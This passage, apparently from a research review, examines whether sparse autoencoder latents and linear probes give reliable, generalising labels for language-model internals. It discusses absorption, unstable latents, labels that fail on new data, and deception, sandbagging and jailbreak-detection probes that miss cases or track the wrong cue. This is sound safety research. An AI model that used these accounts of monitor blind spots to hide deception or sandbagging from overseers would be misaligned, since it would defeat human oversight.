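Chanin and colleagues found the "short" example in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2 models. They had prompted Gemma-2-2B to give the first letter of words and looked for latents that detect each letter. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's firings that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1.) The latent fired on several other words that start with S but did not fire on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fired instead.

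The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe had found, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the main one, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting it to zero made the model much less confident that "short" begins with S, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe's. So the model used the first-letter information, which the autoencoder had stored under the "short" latent instead of the main one.

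To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues collected words whose first letter the probe identified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for that letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and had a direction at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe got right.

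They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Average rates were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries, which fits the explanation that absorption occurs because it reduces the number of active latents. Rates also varied widely between letters. The measured rates probably underestimate the problem, because the measure misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature.

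None of the autoencoders' latents matched the linear probe at identifying first letters. In the sparsest autoencoders, latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In the least sparse ones, latents caught more words but produced more false alarms. This is a serious problem for using latents to monitor rare behaviour, such as deception, because a latent may not fire when the behaviour occurs.

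Larger dictionaries also split features, which Chanin and colleagues consider less harmful than absorption. One Gemma Scope autoencoder had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both labels are accurate, and together the two latents cover the general feature. Absorption differs because the exceptions to a label follow no rule that an interpreter would guess from the examples.

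### Concepts without natural parts

Some concepts vary continuously and have no obvious parts. A concept manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a concept changes smoothly. Delisle and Tan cite *Do sparse autoencoders capture concept manifolds?* (2026), by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, for the argument that some structure in language models is hard to decompose sparsely.

A circle is the simplest example. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and a dictionary covers the circle with $n$ evenly spaced directions. Any point on the circle is then a sum of the two nearest directions. If the circle has a radius of 1 and all times are equally common, the average penalty on the latents' sizes is

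$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

The penalty is 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with sixteen, and it approaches 1 as the number of latents grows. All these dictionaries reconstruct the circle perfectly, so the optimum is to split the concept into as many latents as the dictionary has room for. Dorrell similarly shows that an optimal dictionary keeps splitting categories as it grows.

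The penalty also does not favour one set of cuts over another, because turning all the directions by the same angle leaves the average unchanged. One autoencoder may therefore have a latent centred on three o'clock where another has one centred on half past three. Labels such as "around three o'clock" could be accurate and hold for new inputs, but an interpreter who reads the latents one by one may never notice that they form a circle.

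### Agreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose compared training runs with different random starts before Nelson and colleagues did. According to Delisle and Tan's summary, the 2025 study trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama-3-8B and found that only about 30% of latents were shared between runs. The study also found that, at similar sparsity, autoencoders with a penalty on the latents' sizes agreed more across runs than TopK autoencoders did.

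Delisle and Tan repeated the comparison on ten language models. They counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other run. In most models, about half of the latents were shared, far more than chance would produce. In GPT-2, for example, they used 3,072 latents in 768 dimensions. If two dictionaries of that size were random, a latent's best match in the other dictionary would typically have a similarity of only about 0.12. Two dictionaries with different frozen random directions would therefore share no latents by this standard, even though Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoder came close to a trained dictionary on probing.

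The latents that most affect a model's predictions can be less stable across runs than latents in general. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much worse the model predicted text when they set each one to zero. In five of the ten models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 highest-ranked latents recurred in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents.

They traced this to massive activations, which are outliers in the residual stream at a few positions in the text. These can make a single direction, the first principal component, account for up to 99.9% of the variance. The direction itself is well defined, but a TopK autoencoder has many equally good ways to rebuild it. Suppose it is (1, 0). One latent along (1, 0) with a strength of 1 rebuilds it exactly. So do two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 0.83, because their sideways parts cancel:

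$$0.83\,(0.6,\,0.8)+0.83\,(0.6,\,-0.8)\approx(1,\,0).$$

Many other tilted pairs would work equally well, and different runs produce different ones. Setting one member of a pair to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which disturbs the model and makes the latent look important. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each important latent's contribution, which did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

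TopK limits the number of active latents but not their sizes, so it doesn't favor the single latent over the pair as long as both solutions fit within the limit. A penalty on sizes does, because the sizes add up to 1 for the single latent and 1.67 for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with hardly any change in sparsity or reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the share, from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

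The more stable latents were also more useful in one test. Delisle and Tan chose five important latents and tested whether they could switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, but not when other nouns changed. Training the autoencoder without the dominant direction raised the success rate in Pythia-1.4B from 0% to 37.5%. The gains in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B were much smaller, at 7.1% and 2%.

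The dominant direction also distorts explained variance. An autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. An autoencoder can get an excellent score just by reconstructing the dominant direction accurately, because that direction accounts for nearly all the variance.

The correction had little effect on the share of all latents that recurred, which stayed between 44% and 68% depending on the model. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important latents did not recur, but not why about half of all latents didn't. Delisle and Tan mention another 2026 study, by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the subspaces spanned by groups of latents recur more reliably than the latents themselves. One would expect this if the data determined a subspace but left some freedom to rotate the axes inside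 it.

Stable latents can still be gerrymandered. The penalty on sizes that made the GPT-2 runs agree is of the kind that favors absorption. If absorption gives the lowest loss, two runs may well both learn a latent for "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'", and comparing them would not reveal the exception.

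## Whether labels hold on new data

Testing a label on new inputs can expose a hidden exception to it, even when two training runs share that exception. Researchers have run many such tests, finding a label or a classifier on inputs from one source and applying it to inputs from another.

### One neuron and several labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections of text: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They used the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence as that sentence's activation vector.

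In the same model, the sentences that most activate neuron 221 vary by dataset. Among the Quora questions, they ask about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among the question-answering passages, they begin with a date and report an event, such as an airman ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they describe someone taking out an object, such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

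To see how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the sentences that scored highest on a neuron, the sentences that scored highest on a random direction, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, and they knew which collection it came from but not how the researchers had chosen it.

| Sets of ten sentences | Number | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
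|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, as Szegedy and colleagues had found for images. The patterns were fairly loose, since on average only about seven of the ten sentences fitted. They also changed between collections, with the average neuron having 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. These figures are rough because the sample was small and the annotators had different standards (one reported patterns at almost three times the rate of another).

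### Directions that mean something in only one data set

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which activation space can represent a concept. A global concept becomes more common along some direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only within the region occupied by one collection of text. A local concept is a cluster without a direction. For example, sentences about mathematics might lie close together even though no direction leads to increasingly mathematical sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues think the annotators mostly saw local concepts, because the top sentences for a direction are often close neighbours and therefore resemble one another.

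They looked for the other two kinds by counting words. They sorted the sentences of each collection into five equal groups by their score on a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or steadily less frequent from one group to the next. In each collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four collections. If the trends in the four collections were unrelated, we would expect about 0.5% (the product of the four shares), so some global directions probably exist. But only about 7% of the trends in the novels held in all four collections.

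A dataset-level direction is a close counterpart of "grue". An interpreter who has only the Quora questions would label neuron 221 "questions about songs", and the top sentences would support that label. But the top sentences are about songs only if they come from Quora. They are about dated events if they come from the question-answering passages, and about people taking things out if they come from a novel. The source of the sentence corresponds to Goodman's time *t*, because the simple label and one that switches by source agree on everything the interpreter has examined. Unlike with "grue", the switching label is the accurate one, and the interpreter doesn't have to wait until *t* to check, because another collection of text is easy to find.

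This can happen without a switch in the network. Suppose the Quora questions lie around the point (0, 10), the sentences from novels lie around (0, −10), and the first coordinate varies between −1 and 1 in both groups. The direction (1, 0) ranks the sentences in each group by their first coordinate, but the top sentences of one group need not resemble those of the other. BERT's activation vectors seem to form separate groups, because a linear classifier could separate most of the collections with high accuracy.

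### How well the labels of latents carry over

Many automatic labels fail even on new text of the same kind. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) had a language model name 11,082 latents after reading passages from descriptions of clinical trials. A second language model received only the name and had to pick which new passages activated the latent. Of the names, 1,772 (16%) passed a fairly strict threshold. When Shen used neurons or a random dictionary instead, the share of features that could be named was roughly half as large, so the trained dictionary helped.

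Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested labels on text from other sources, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,072 latents on vectors that represent whole medical texts. A language model labelled the latents using texts from a single collection. They then measured how well the labels predicted which latents would fire on new texts from that collection and on texts from five others. The correlation between prediction and firing was 0.44 on the original collection. On the other five it ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, and was highest for a collection of medical articles much like the original.

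The labels therefore kept much of their predictive value, and did better than labels for the original vectors' coordinates on every collection. But a list of each latent's most distinctive words predicted firing about as well as the language model's description, which suggests many labels describe little more than a topic. Topics are probably among the easiest things to transfer between medical collections.

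Five doctors did much better than the language model, correctly predicting 27 of 30 cases. However, Bouchacourt and Brison had drawn the latents for this test from the 60 with the best automatic scores.

### Latents and linear probes on shifted data

Classifiers, like labels, can be tested on new data. A linear probe uses every coordinate of the activation vector, so it has many ways to fit accidental patterns in its training data. A classifier that uses only a few latents has fewer, and if each latent represents a real concept, one might expect the classifier to perform better on unfamiliar inputs.

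Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using activation vectors from the language model Gemma-2-9B. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they selected the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. Compared with a range of ordinary methods, these classifiers performed best on 2.2% of tasks.

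They then created or found shifted versions of eight tasks. They changed the language in three, and altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in three others. The last two were existing, harder versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. Ordinary logistic regression on the whole activation vector generally did better on the shifted inputs than logistic regression on the latents.

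One of the tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", and one latent had the label "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC was 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent activated most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French. A better label would have been "the English phrase 'living room'", but the English examples fit both labels equally well.

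The researchers also checked whether irrelevant latents had caused the classifiers to fail. They had a language model rank the latents by relevance, based on their labels, and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.02 in one task and 0.05 in another, much less than the shift had lowered it, so the relevant latents themselves had failed to generalise.

A latent can also predict well even when its label is wrong. One latent detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

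In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind report a similar result for classifiers that detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. The training data included jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. The test data came from other sources and used different jailbreaks. Both sets also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a harmful question.

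A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on data like its training data and 0.999 on shifted data containing new jailbreaks. The best single latent did worse on both. Classifiers with five or more latents were nearly perfect on the familiar data, but their performance dropped more on the shifted data than the linear probe's did. The team had expected the opposite. Some of the drop came from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. Training a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals lowered AUC by about 0.002 on familiar data and 0.04 to 0.05 on shifted data.

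The comparison may slightly understate the usefulness of the latents. The team had used them to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and removed such differences before training either kind of classifier. If the team hadn't removed them, the linear probe might have learned to use question marks as evidence of harmlessness.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, got more mixed results with a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They selected latents and trained linear probes on 2,000 questions about short passages, and found accuracies of about 0.8 for the best latents and 0.9 for the probes on further questions of this kind. They then tried four other sets of questions:

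- On a similar set of questions about passages, a few latents did as well as the linear probe.
- On equations, some of which contained an unknown variable, several latents and the probe did well.
- On yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly.
- On questions about the ages of people, some of them celebrities and others invented, some latents did well and the probe did badly.

On each of these sets, some latent reached an accuracy above 80%, but often not one that a researcher would have chosen based on the original questions. Linear probes had a similar problem, since probes trained on different random samples of the same questions performed about equally well on familiar data but varied a lot on the other sets.

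Newer autoencoders have not changed the overall results much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a design that clearly beats older ones on a standard benchmark but is only slightly better on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.

### When latents or labels help

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report better results for latents. They added up each latent's activity over a whole text and recorded only whether the total exceeded a threshold. Classifiers trained on these records often did better than linear probes on tasks such as detecting toxic language. Classifiers trained on English also worked in other languages, with a moderate loss in performance, so not all useful latents are as tied to English as the one for living rooms. But the linear probes used only the last word fragment of each text, and Kantamneni and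 colleagues found that latents lost much of a similar advantage when the linear method could also use the whole text.

Bouchacourt and Brison trained a search system to match medical questions with relevant texts. On the collections least like the training data, sparse versions of the system often matched or beat dense ones. With Google's Gemini vectors, for example, the sparse versions scored 47.9 on one set of medical questions, and the dense version scored 38.7. But the original vectors scored 52.5 without any further training. A smaller dense system also did about as well as the sparse ones in many cases. Bouchacourt and Brison therefore credit the advantage mainly to limited capacity, which makes a system less likely to fit its training data too closely. Because a sparse code is one way to limit capacity, its success here doesn't show that its directions are the right ones.

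Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that the right directions would help a great deal. They consider new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, along the directions

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87),$$

and that exactly two features are present in each input, with a strength of 1. An interpreter wants to detect the first feature. The training inputs contain features 1 and 2, or features 2 and 3, so their activation vectors are $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The linear boundary halfway between these points separates them perfectly. A new input with features 1 and 3 has the activation vector $(0.5, -0.87)$, which lies exactly on that boundary, so the probe cannot classify it. Someone who knew the three directions could solve the problem, because $v_1+v_3$ is the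 only sum of two of them that gives this vector.

In experiments with planted features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders also failed on new combinations. They replaced the autoencoder's one-step encoder with a separate search for the best sparse sum for each input. This did not close the gap when they kept the autoencoder's dictionary of learned directions, but with the true dictionary the same search recovered the features almost perfectly. The main problem was therefore the learned directions. This fits the results of Korznikov and colleagues, whose autoencoders rebuilt artificial data fairly well from mostly wrong directions. Poor performance on shifted data may be a reason to doubt current dictionaries more than to doubt that sparse features generalise.

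Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on the Google DeepMind post. He thinks a classifier built on even a perfect set of latents might not generalise better than a linear probe if the only constraint is that it use few of them. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the classifier may use.

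Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran a similar test with principal components instead of latents. They trained linear probes to detect deception in role-playing scenarios, then applied them to other kinds of deception, such as a model reporting on its own insider trading or deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). For each of the first 100 principal components of the training data, a language model read the highest- and lowest-scoring examples, described the contrast, and rated how general it was. Yoo and Skapars then trained a probe on the 19 highest-rated components. For comparison, they also chose components using the correct answers for the new data.

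| Directions available to the probe | Insider trading report, AUC | Sandbagging, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components with the most general descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using answers from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The 19 components with the most general descriptions did better than the 19 with the largest variance. This is some of the best evidence that labels can help to choose directions that will work on new data. The comparison also resembles a test of Goodman's idea of entrenchment, because the language model had to judge from a description in ordinary words whether a contrast would extend to other cases. But the improvement was small for sandbagging, and all the results come from one model and one training set.

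### What a test can rule out

Testing a label's predictions on new data can rule the label out. "Questions about songs" fails for neuron 221 on Wikipedia text, and "mentions of living rooms" fails on French text. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives an example that matters more for safety. Its deception probes were trained on data from models told to deceive, but in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples the model had answered correctly. The probes scored these examples the same as the rest, so they were detecting the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself.

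A failed prediction does not always count against the label, because the test data may be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as acceptable or not. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with 25% of the marks. On the sentences with apparently wrong marks, the latent was much more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original marks. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have been less accurate than the regression on the rest.

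Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose a label has been right about every input so far and $N$ inputs remain. There are $2^N$ ways to assign a yes or no to those inputs, and each defines a possible label that fits the record equally well. Averaged over these possible labels, any set of predictions for the remaining inputs is right exactly half the time. If we treated every possible label as equally likely, a perfect record would therefore give us no evidence about the next input.

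Considering only linear readouts makes the problem more manageable. Let $w$ be a readout that has given the right score on every tested input, and let $u$ be any vector perpendicular to all the tested activation vectors. For each tested vector $h$,

$$(w+u)^\top h=w^\top h+u^\top h=w^\top h ,$$

so the readout $w+u$ has exactly the same record as $w$. In the example of the wolves in the snow, all the sampled vectors lay on one line, which left many such rivals. Each test with an activation vector outside the space spanned by the earlier ones reduces the freedom to choose $u$ by one dimension. Once the tests span the whole activation space, no rival of this kind remains.

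This works only if a single linear readout gives the right score for all inputs, including those nobody has tried. Bolukbasi and colleagues had far more sentences than BERT has coordinates, but the relation between directions and words still differed from one collection of sentences to the next. To assume that the same readout works everywhere is therefore to make a prediction about new inputs.

### Choosing what to test on

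Researchers can't test a label on every kind of input, so they have to choose which differences to test. *Rift* (2026) reports a deception probe that had an AUC of 1.000 in all six tests on a subject area it wasn't trained on. But the examples in every area followed the same template. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise this template, which varying the subject could not reveal. Researchers will find the result impressive if they think deception about geography is very different from deception about science, but not if they think the wording matters more.

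Such judgements can be wrong. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect when a language model has invented something its source material does not support. Their training data included summaries but no dialogues, yet on a new data set their AUC was between 0.64 and 0.70 on summaries and between 0.68 and 0.80 on dialogues. The two sets of summaries shared a task, but that similarity evidently did not determine how well the probes worked.

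The choice also depends on what the label is for. The living-room latent's failure in French doesn't matter to someone who uses it to search English property listings, but it does matter to someone who claims that the network represents the concept of a living room by this latent. Deciding whether the English and French phrases count as the same thing requires a judgement of similarity, which Quine thought people rely on in induction. So tests on new data cannot fully replace that judgement.

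Before trusting a label on a new collection of text, an interpreter can check whether the text's activation vectors fall in the region where she tested the label. The linear classifier that separated BERT's collections would have shown an interpreter who knew only the Quora questions that the other collections lay elsewhere. She is still judging similarity, but by how the network treats the inputs instead of how they look to people. The check cannot show which differences in activation space will affect whether the label holds.

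### Interventions as predictions

Most of the $2^N$ rivals arguably do not matter, because nobody has a reason to believe that a latent for living rooms will start responding to kitchens after some arbitrary date. The rivals worth considering are those that someone has a reason to propose, such as the template instead of the deception, the English phrase instead of the concept, or the snow instead of the wolf. There are far fewer of these, and a varied set of tests can separate many of them.

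Interventions can separate some explanations that fit the same observations. Suppose a direction's score is high whenever a model refuses a request. The direction may help cause the refusal, or both may result from something earlier in the network. If the score and the refusal always occur together, observing more refusals will not distinguish these explanations, but the explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the score directly. An intervention can also separate features that always occur together in the data, because it can produce activation vectors that no input in the sample produced. In the wolf example, a researcher could add the wolf direction alone to the activation vector and see whether the network then describes a wolf, snow or both.

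In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set out how much such results can establish. They distinguish three kinds of question, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Does the score go together with refusal?
- Does changing the score change how often the model refuses?
- Would the model have refused this particular request if the score had been different?

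Evidence on one of these questions is not automatically evidence on the next. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than what the methods used had established.

A successful intervention shows that changing a direction is enough to change the behaviour under the conditions tested. It does not show that the model normally uses that direction or that no other would work equally well, and the same change may affect several concepts at once. Some of the random controls of Korznikov and colleagues came close to trained dictionaries in tests of editing, so an arbitrary direction might have done nearly as well. An intervention can also push the network into a state that no real input would produce, where its response may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

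Interventions rule out rival hypotheses that observation cannot, but their results also come from a limited set of inputs. Joshi and colleagues point out that making a model refuse some requests more often does not guarantee the same effect on new jailbreaks, and they cite work in which changes to what a model knows disappeared when someone rephrased the question. Goodman's problem therefore applies to "adding this direction causes refusal" as well as to "this direction represents refusal", because both claims have to project to new cases.

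In their view, evidence can only narrow the possible explanations to a group that the available tests cannot tell apart, and more varied tests make the group smaller. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. They likewise attribute the failures that Kantamneni and colleagues found to training data that had not varied enough to determine which features should generalise.

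How small the group has to be depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two classes requires knowing the representation only up to an invertible linear map and a shift, since a linear readout can adjust to both. Steering a model's behaviour may require finding the right subspace, but not the right axes within it. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions. The weaker requirement for classification may explain why a linear probe recognised harmful requests almost perfectly under new jailbreaks, although nobody had identified the directions that the model uses. Labelling individual directions requires much stronger evidence.
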